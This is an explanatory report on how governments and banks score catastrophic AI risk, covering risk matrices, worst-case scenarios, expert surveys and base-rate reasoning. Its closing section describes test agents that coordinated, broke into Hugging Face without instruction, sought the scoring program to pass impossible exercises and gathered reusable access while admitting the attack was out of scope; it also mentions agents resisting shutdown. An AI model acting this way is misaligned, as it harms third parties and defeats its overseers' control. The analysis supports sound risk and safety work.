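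A longer horizon raises the score of almost every risk, but it raises the scores of growing risks the most. Suppose a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, while a national AI failure has a 0.01% chance this year and that chance triples every year. The dam failure is more likely over two years (0.2% against 0.04%), but the AI failure is more likely over five (about 1.2% against 0.5%). Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, called the rate at which a risk changes its "velocity" and urged the committee to have the government assess it.

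The committee recommended a five-year horizon, yearly reassessment, and an additional 15-year assessment for unlikely, long-term and very serious risks. In the UK *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed to look up to five years ahead for some risks and to update the assessment continuously. They said they would assess chronic risks separately, but did not take up the 15-year assessment.

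The 2026 National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but still only the next two for malicious acts. The UK Government explains that malicious threats can change much more quickly. But a short horizon is most likely to understate the risks that change fastest, which could include attacks that use AI. Frequent updates partly make up for this, since next year's assessment would show an increase, but they don't help if the protection takes five years to build.

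### Reasonable worst cases

Assessors must first choose which version of a risk to score. British departments use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the guide to the 2026 register defines as the worst plausible version after officials exclude "highly unlikely extremes". Under a Cabinet Office method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". The paper also lists a lack of evidence among the problems that can make a proposed risk impossible to assess.

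This is sensible for many hazards. A council planning for floods needs to know roughly how many people to evacuate, and a scenario in which the whole country is under water would not help. But excluding the extremes can remove most of the risk when the worst outcomes are far worse than the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI failure would cost $100 million in 90% of cases, $1 billion in 9% and $1 trillion in 1%. The average cost is then

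0.9 × $100 million + 0.09 × $1 billion + 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10.18 billion

Excluding the 1% of extreme cases would cut the expected loss by 98%, to $180 million, before anyone used the matrix.

Covid-19 shows how much depends on the choice of scenario. The 2017 register gave pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases, such as new coronaviruses, the same likelihood score, 4 out of 5. Its influenza scenario involved between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths, and its scenario for emerging diseases involved up to 100. By November 18, 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19, more than 1,600 times the maximum in the emerging diseases scenario.

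The government had therefore imagined a disaster on this scale, but its plans concentrated on influenza. NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, lists overreliance on that one scenario first in its summary of the inquiry's criticisms. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, the most senior civil servant when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act partly because it focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was.

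The government has since made its pandemic scenario much broader. The 2026 register includes "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes half the population ill. The government gives this pandemic a 5% to 25% chance of happening within five years and the highest impact score. Officials have also changed how they score impact, so that the most severe harms now determine the score. In 2021 John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, complained that they averaged the scores for different kinds of harm, so a disaster that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for each of six other kinds would average less than 2.

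The register ranks some rare disasters highly. The government rates a national power cut as unlikely and still includes it among the most significant risks. But engineers understand such failures well, and Spain and Portugal had a major power cut in 2025. An AI system that nobody can stop has no such precedent, so officials could more easily exclude it as an extreme scenario.

Assessments of particular sectors also use this method. The UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025) uses similar scenarios, covers the next five years and discounts "extreme or implausible variations". A health planner who used this approach for AI might score the loss of a hospital's scheduling agent for a day but never consider the case in which agents at many hospitals resist being switched off.

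### Starting from the consequences

One alternative is to rank risks by their consequences first and consider likelihood later. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the House of Lords committee that different disasters often have similar knock-on effects, and suggested that planners "think in reverse" from those effects. The committee proposed a second matrix that would compare a risk's impact with the country's vulnerability to it. With this approach, a hospital with no paper records could give high priority to the risk of losing all its AI systems at once, without first agreeing on the probability. The OCC similarly advises ranking AI uses partly by their potential consequences. The government said it would consider a more focused vulnerability approach, but the 2026 guide still plots impact against likelihood.

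The committee also recommended grouping risks by what planners know about them, using a system devised by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn. One group contains severe risks with a known, low probability. Another contains risks whose probability and harm are both uncertain and whose damage would be irreversible and widespread. A permanent loss of control over AI seems to belong in the second group. Placing it in a single box on a risk matrix would imply that its probability and harm are known far better than they are.

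Nuclear regulators choose the consequence first and then set a limit on its probability. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American operators must show that each reactor's annual chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and that its annual chance of a large radiation release is below 1 in a million. A country with 100 reactors exactly at these limits would expect core damage about once a century and a large release about once in 10,000 years.

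AI developers are far from setting a numerical limit on risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from other dangerous industries. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A numerical limit would also be hard to enforce. Nuclear engineers can estimate an accident's probability from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for misalignment.

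Banks already have a method called a reverse stress test, in which a bank assumes that it has failed and works backwards to find out what could have caused this. An ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a deep recession, and calculates the bank's losses. After the 2008 crisis, the FSA required many British banks and insurers to run reverse stress tests.

For the payments agent, staff could start by imagining that the bank has been unable to make payments for three days. They might conclude that this would happen if the agent flooded the system with false refunds, nobody could cancel its access, and the backup ran on the same faulty model. Staff can check whether the last two conditions hold today. If they do, the bank can fix them without deciding whether a misread date, an attacker or a misaligned goal is most likely to cause the false refunds.

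The bank considers probability only at the end of a reverse stress test, so a low likelihood score can't remove the scenario at the start. But the committee that reads the results can still dismiss them as far-fetched. An ordinary reverse stress test also covers only one firm's failure, so a regulator would have to run a similar exercise for the whole payment system.

Another option is to replace the single worst case with several scenarios. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include a move away from single reasonable worst cases, and the government had already agreed in 2022 to use several scenarios where their effects would differ. For AI, a bank could use the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues propose. It might plan in detail for an agent that ignores instructions for an hour, take part in a national exercise on failures at many banks, and record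 permanent loss of control as a matter for developers and governments. The drawback is that more scenarios make an assessment longer, and the House of Lords committee had already found the national assessment too long to be useful.

### Tiny probabilities and vast harms

If matrices rank catastrophes badly, it might seem best to abandon them and rank everything by expected loss. But this runs into the same trouble as Pascal's wager, since a large enough harm can outweigh any probability. Suppose a risk manager values each human life at $10 million. The loss of all 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, before counting future generations. If someone puts the yearly chance of an AI system causing this at one in a billion, the expected loss is

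0.000000001 × $80,000,000,000,000,000 = $80 million a year

That would put extinction far above the refund errors, which have an expected loss of $600,000. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss from extinction falls to $80,000 and the refund errors rank higher. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, so the ranking would depend entirely on a number that someone made up. The same person could also assign a one-in-a-billion chance to an imagined physics experiment destroying the planet, which would then rank level with AI.

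Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". In Nick Bostrom's telling, a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however unlikely he thinks the mugger is to return, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

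A common answer is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the result depends on how finely people divide a scenario. If staff split a one-in-1,000 chance of a national AI failure into 10,000 equally likely scenarios by cause and location, each would have a one-in-10-million chance, and the bank would ignore them all. Another answer is to cap the harm, as the top band of a matrix does. That cap made the bank underrate a $10 billion loss, but it also keeps an imaginary physics disaster from dominating its risk register.

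The objection is strong against one-in-a-billion guesses but much weaker against the worked example's 0.1% chance per year. Banks already take probabilities like that seriously. International capital rules for loans, for instance, aim to cover losses that a bank should exceed in no more than one year in 1,000. A catastrophic AI scenario may deserve similar treatment if its probability is closer to one in 1,000 than to one in a billion, but a matrix whose lowest band covers everything below 1% gives both the same score.

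## How likely experts and practitioners think a catastrophe is

A bank that stopped using its risk matrix would still need some idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Three surveys between September 2025 and July 2026 asked experts or practitioners for estimates.

Most of the typical answers imply a chance of more than one in 10,000 a year, and some imply more than one in 100. But the researchers used very different definitions of catastrophe, which account for much of the spread.

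### The MIT-led panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and before each new round they see the others' answers and reasons. They can then correct misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to the most senior expert. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

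The researchers found people through a database of authors and conference attendees, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. Of the invitations the researchers could count, 20% led to participation. More than two thirds of the participants who named a type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at frontier developers.

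MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, mentions risk and governance staff from financial services and other large companies among the participants. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where two of the contributing authors work, paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis.

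The study divided AI risk into 24 areas, from discrimination to weapons, and each expert rated only the areas they said they knew. For each area, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

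On current trends, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The table shows five of them.

| Risk area | Chance of catastrophe in five years, current trends | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
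| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The figures for unintended goals come closest to measuring the risk of catastrophic misalignment. The experts thought that fairly ordinary measures would nearly halve the chance, but no area's estimate fell below 5%. The researchers described these measures only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing system. They also note that the riskiest areas had the most room to fall, so a large drop doesn't show that a risk is easy to reduce.

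### What the panel's 17% means

The researchers counted a harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or a financial loss of at least $100 billion. They also included eight other kinds of harm, such as a worldwide loss of privacy or the collapse of democracy. Two experts could therefore both give unintended goals a 17% chance of catastrophe while one imagined human extinction and the other a $100 billion loss in the stock market.

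The published scale does not require the $100 billion to come from a single event. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some kinds of damage already exceed $10 billion a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, the institute's experts expect losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, so the total from 2026 onwards would pass $100 billion during 2029. AI plays a part in only some of these crimes, but an expert could reasonably expect fraud to reach the scale's "catastrophic" threshold without any single major disaster.

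The 24 areas also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons, as the researchers note. Adding up 18 areas at 10% each would give 180%, which is impossible. If the 18 catastrophes were unrelated to one another, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the scenarios were mostly the same few events under different names, their combined probability might not be much higher than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single one. The researchers didn't ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

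The percentages are also averages, which can hide disagreement. If eight of ten experts gave a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other two gave 77%, the average would be 17%, although none of them held that view and the median, the middle of the ranked answers, would be 2%. The researchers found that the panel disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe. They name misalignment as one of the areas with more disagreement because it has no past cases to go by.

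The people who rated misalignment were among the 125 of 272 experts who had chosen it as a field they knew. People who have spent years studying misalignment probably worry about it more than most people do. When all 272 experts picked the three areas that concerned them most, whatever their field, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, and misalignment was not among the top five.

The researchers argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many safety frameworks, and MIT Sloan calls the results "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The frameworks the researchers cite are for dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and estimate its chance of failing from the records of similar ones, and the owner can lower the water if the risk is too high. The panel's figures are opinions about a whole technology, and the researchers describe 10% as a reference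 level for comparing the areas, not an objective threshold.

A bank could accept the 17% figure and still do nothing about it. Spread evenly over five years, it is about 3.7% a year. On the five-by-five grid described earlier, that likelihood falls in the second band and a catastrophe falls in the top severity band, so the risk scores 2 × 5 = 10, below the 12 for refund errors.

### Who is exposed and who should act

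The panel rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. For finance, the experts were thinking largely of fraud, attacks on AI systems and system failures. Health care scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and relying too much on AI. Sector guidance already covers much the same risks, so the ratings give a bank or hospital little reason to think the guidance has the wrong priorities for its operations.

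The panel gave developers and governance bodies most of the responsibility for nearly every risk. It considered users and the public the most vulnerable and gave them much less responsibility. It gave moderate to high responsibility for many risks to what the study calls deployers, such as a bank that installs an AI agent.

This mostly supports the view that a hospital can leave model alignment to others. It also shows that someone can think catastrophe is quite likely and still want to keep it off the hospital's list. But the same experts saw a 14% to 17% chance of catastrophe from competition between developers and from failures of governance. They gave the main responsibility to two groups but doubted that either would carry it out well.

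### National security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who are closer to practitioners. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, including diplomats, intelligence officials and retired generals. Of the 111, 87% work or have worked for the US government, and half of that group have served for at least ten years.

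The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. It collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026, so OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face can't have influenced them.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters near both ends, so few respondents' estimates were close to the median.

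They were much less worried about mass death. When asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% put the chance at 10% or more. Most put it lower, typically between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents therefore seem to think that AI could escape human control without killing people on that scale. The question about control set no minimum harm, so some may have imagined a permanent takeover, and others something like the bank's agent that keeps issuing refunds for an hour after staff tell it to stop.

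Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of those surveyed, 35% would accept a risk of less than 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a figure.

Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the likely risk and the acceptable risk:

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 | Number of people |
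|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower | 39% | 22 |

The institute's headline figure of 61% combines the top two rows, which is 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Someone in the middle row may not be over their own limit, because a person who expects a 2% risk and would accept 4% gives the same range for both. According to one chart title in the institute's report, "most experts" put the risk above the level they accept, but only 45% did. It is still striking that 25 people in a group of mostly current and former officials think society is running a greater risk than it should.

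The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. The non-profit has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that supporters do not determine the conclusions. A sponsor with a known position can still affect who accepts an invitation, even if it has no influence on the questions.

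The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. They did not try to get a representative sample, and they expect it to include too many people who see AI as an important issue. 85% of respondents work on AI risks or opportunities as part of their job. Experts in defence are also not necessarily used to putting numbers on uncertainty, and 17 of the 111 respondents gave contradictory dates for human-level AI, such as a year with a 10% chance of arrival that came after the year with a 50% chance.

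### The forecasting panel

Two of the four people who wrote the national security survey work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the institute's panel, LEAP, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Narayanan, who objects to basing policy on probabilities of extinction, co-wrote the paper. The institute also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions.

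Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked about two sizes of disaster. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by then. They most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

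In the larger disaster, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. For this scenario, the institute asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Slow progress would leave AI as a capable assistant, while rapid progress would produce systems that match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

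| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

One overall figure would depend on how likely rapid progress is, and that has already caused confusion. When the panel began in 2025, the institute reported a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that the experts had been predicting how their fellow panellists would later judge the matter, not how likely rapid progress was. The institute then revised its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

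### Putting the estimates on one scale

The estimates are easier to compare as yearly rates. If *p* is the chance over *n* years, and the danger is the same every year, the chance in any one year is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

The danger probably isn't the same every year, since AI is improving quickly, but the conversion is good enough to show the pattern.

| Survey and event | What counts | Stated chance | Per year |
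|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| MIT-led panel, unintended goals | Over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | about 17% in five years | 3.7% |
| National security survey, catastrophe | Over 10 million deaths | typically 1% to 5% by 2050 | 0.04% to 0.2% |
| LEAP, catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies | 1% to 5% by 2050 | 0.04% to 0.2% |

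The two estimates that a $100 billion loss could satisfy are close together, as are the two that require mass death, but the two pairs differ by a factor of about 20 to 100. The MIT-led panel, at 17%, and LEAP's experts, at 1%, answered different questions, so they may largely agree about the world even though a newspaper could report the gap as a dispute between alarmed and calm experts. Some of the closeness within each pair is luck, because the estimates in it also measure different things. The MIT-led figure is an average for one cause among 24, while LEAP reports medians for AI of any kind. The threshold was 10 million deaths for the national security respondents and 800 million for LEAP's experts.

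Even the lowest rate in the table, 0.04% a year (about one in 2,500), is four times the one-in-10,000 benchmark that American nuclear regulators use for core damage at a reactor. If the estimates are roughly right, an AI catastrophe is likely enough to belong in ordinary risk work by the standards of industries that already plan for rare disasters.

It is much harder to say whether the estimates are roughly right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring as problems with expert surveys. Anchoring means that people's answers drift towards figures they have just seen. The national security respondents chose from a list of ranges when they estimated the chance of catastrophe but typed in their own number for loss of control. A list with several options below 5% may lead people to think that low answers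 are normal, and people tend to enter round numbers in an empty box. That could explain part of the gap between their 33% for loss of control and their 1% to 5% for catastrophe, though nobody tested it.

### Disagreement that remains

People also disagree when they answer exactly the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists, spent four months making and debating forecasts about threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

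| | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% |

The specialists were more pessimistic in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. But the gap was wider for AI than for all causes together, so general pessimism doesn't fully explain the disagreement about AI.

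By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too hopeful about clean energy, and both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, and the experts 24.6%. Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions was unrelated to how worried they were about extinction. The results, including the experts' better forecasts on the AI tests, are therefore a weak reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' higher ones.

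The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly to work through their differences. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The gap didn't come from differing definitions, because both groups had agreed that the term covered extinction or a permanent collapse of the economy or population. Neither group changed its view much. Their estimates were closer for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Most of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong, but not before the end of this century.

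Different expectations about how fast AI will progress probably explain some of the differences in 2026 too. The median national security respondent expects AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP's experts see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100, and if so, their median date is 2050. LEAP's definition is stricter, because the system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs, for no more than five times what a person would cost. That may account for a few of the 18 years between the two dates. Since LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely, two people who disagree only about the pace of AI could easily give estimates of that risk that differ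 fivefold.

### Whether practitioners see the risk as remote

The national security survey is the best available evidence against the idea that practitioners in general dismiss catastrophic AI scenarios. If every respondent answered the question about losing control of AI, about 97 of them put the chance at 10% or more. Those 97 would be 28% of everyone the institute invited, even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a chance below 10%. The same calculation gives only 29 people, or 8%, for a catastrophe with over 10 million deaths.

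These practitioners are unusual, however, because defence work routinely involves planning for enemies and worst cases, and most of the respondents already dealt with AI risk. They were also thinking more about enemies than about misalignment. When they ranked the main threats from AI, 72% put hostile misuse in their top three, and 39% included people gradually handing over control to AI. A hospital administrator or a bank compliance officer might answer quite differently.

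Some of the respondents' comments support the claim that practitioners see the risk as remote. Several wrote that their colleagues underrate misalignment and loss of control, and many thought the national security community was underestimating how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. This is second-hand evidence, and people who specialise in a danger often feel that everyone else neglects it. But if they are right, the survey reached a worried minority of their profession.

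The MIT-led panel included risk staff from banks and other companies, but the published results don't separate their answers from those of the academics, who greatly outnumbered them.

The claim therefore looks too broad for national security and remains untested for banks and hospitals. The Forecasting Research Institute has a suitable question, about an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and has answers from experts, superforecasters and the public for comparison. Someone could put it to a random sample of bank risk managers and also ask them who should deal with the risk. If the managers, like the experts, said something like 60% by 2050, their frameworks would be leaving out a danger they believe in, and misjudgement would be a poor explanation for the omission. It would then make more sense to look at how they divide up responsibility, what their committees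 have time for and how they score rare events. An answer near the public's 35% would be harder to interpret, because it is lower than the experts' figure but still too high for the managers to consider the event remote.

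## What past experience and recent incidents show

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on a national or global scale. This is weak evidence about the risk, because such an event would be rare anyway, but a bank's risk manager could take it as a good reason to leave the scenario out of the risk register. A smaller failure did occur in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

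### What ten quiet years can show

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% every year. That would be a hundred times the limit that American regulators set for core damage at a nuclear reactor. The chance of ten years in a row without a catastrophe would still be

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

A quiet decade is therefore what people should expect even if the risk is intolerably high. The calculation also works in reverse. To find the highest yearly chance *p* that still gives ten quiet years at least a 5% probability, the usual cut-off, solve

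(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Taken alone, ten years without a catastrophe rule out a yearly chance above about 26%, with 95% confidence, but hardly anyone thinks the chance is that high. The highest yearly rate implied by the recent surveys was 3.9%, for an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Even at that rate, there would be a 67% chance of ten years without one.

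The record does even less to settle an argument between two low estimates. Imagine a manager who thinks a yearly chance of 1% and a yearly chance of 0.01% are equally plausible. Ten quiet years have a probability of 90.4% under the first estimate and 99.9% under the second. After seeing them, the manager should put the odds on the higher estimate at

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.999) ≈ 48%

A decade of experience has moved the manager from 50% to 48%.

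Ten years also overstates the relevant experience. Businesses have used agents that work alone for hours on real systems for perhaps two years, and two years without a catastrophe are consistent with a yearly chance of up to 78%. The risk probably isn't constant either, since each generation of agents can do more than the last.

Human extinction is a special case, because nobody would be alive to record it. People can only look back on a history in which they survived, an effect Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called "anthropic shadow". Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from survival, but it is another reason not to find the empty record very reassuring.

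### Counting banks instead of years

Insurers make up for short records by pooling the records of many similar policyholders. If 100 banks each ran a payments agent for ten years without a serious failure, that would be 1,000 bank-years of experience, and the upper bound on each bank's yearly chance of such a failure would fall to about 0.3%.

This works only if the banks' failures are independent. If a fault in a shared model would make every bank's agent fail at once, 100 banks without an incident provide no more information about that fault than one does.

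| How the 100 banks' agents fail | Independent observations in ten years | Highest yearly chance left open |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank separately | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| In five groups, each sharing a model | 50 | 5.8% |
| All together | 10 | 26% |

Real banks fall between these rows. They give their agents different permissions, so a fault in the model might do damage at only some of them. But regulators doubt that the banks are close to the top row. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board warned that heavy reliance on the same models and specialised hardware could create vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI* (2025). Different models may also share faults. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke in November 2026 of traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could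 Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports.

If a hundred banks used AI agents for ten years without incident, that would be good evidence that individual banks rarely get into trouble with their agents. It would still provide only ten years of evidence about a national payments collapse, because the number of banks hardly matters when they would all fail together.

### Learning the odds from experience

People who learn about a risk from their own experience tend to give rare events too little weight, as Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave students pairs of gambles. Some read a description of the odds. Others could press two unlabelled buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice that counted.

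In one problem, the students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds, but by only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

Small samples account for much of this. The typical student pressed the two buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times each. The chance of pressing the risky button seven times and never seeing the loss is

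0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

The risky button would have looked entirely safe to nearly half of such students. Hertwig and colleagues also found that students gave more weight to what they had seen most recently. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in a 2006 reply that chance differences in what the students saw explain most of the gap, so the students need not have misread any of it.

A bank risk manager who has seen ten quiet years may remember and weigh every one of them correctly and still underestimate the risk, because ten years is too small a sample. Training the manager to reason better about past cases wouldn't help much.

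Unlike the students, the manager can also read published estimates of the risk, but these may help less than they should. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2011) found that people who had both a description of the odds and feedback from repeated choices behaved much like people who had only the feedback. Nobody seems to have run these experiments on risk managers, and losing points in a laboratory is very different from losing control of AI.

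### When a vivid case arrives

Other research suggests the opposite. In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. He thought this happens mainly when the outcome arouses strong emotions.

Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

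| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid losing the money when the loss was almost certain, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock, even though its probability had risen 99-fold. Sunstein argued that governments face the same problem after a frightening event, when the public may demand expensive protection against something very unlikely to happen again.

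Both findings can be true of the same manager. Until a bad case occurs, experience suggests that there is nothing to worry about. After a frightening one, the manager may picture it so clearly that its probability no longer seems to matter. Such a manager would leave catastrophic AI scenarios out of the risk register beforehand and rank them too high afterwards, possibly within the same year.

The break-in of July 2026 could have produced this kind of reversal. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) cites one source as saying that the break-in had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. That might be probability neglect, or it might be a sensible correction by banks that had never asked what their agents would do if a task turned out to be impossible. Deciding between the two would require knowing what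 the incident showed about the risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own exercise, and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Without being asked to by any person, some 700 went on to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and reached its private data and internal systems.

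The activity that led to the break-in began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. The company investigated, paused a number of tests, dealt with the weakness it had found and restarted on July 7. The next day, a new group of agents was exchanging messages. Unlike NASA, which accepted damaged seals, OpenAI tried to fix the fault, but in both cases work resumed before anyone fully understood the warning.

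Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fullest account of why the agents did it. The researchers had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

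| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the exercises, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to exercises, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access or infrastructure that the agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target of the exercise reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

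For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to learn about the scoring program. Perhaps a third of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way, and agents given one of these were looking for another way to pass. They believed the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, but it didn't, so the attack did not serve even the agents' own goals.

None of these ordinary motives resembles a wish to harm people or take power. But two thirds of the agents were also interested in access that might be useful later. This is a small example of behavior AI safety researchers have long worried about, in which systems with harmless aims seek resources because resources help with almost any aim.

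### What the agents knew

Unlike an agent that refunds a customer twice through a misunderstanding, the agents in the break-in often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, though it continued with other parts of the attack. Such concerns rarely stopped the agents. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that the task was impossible and noted "peers doing it".

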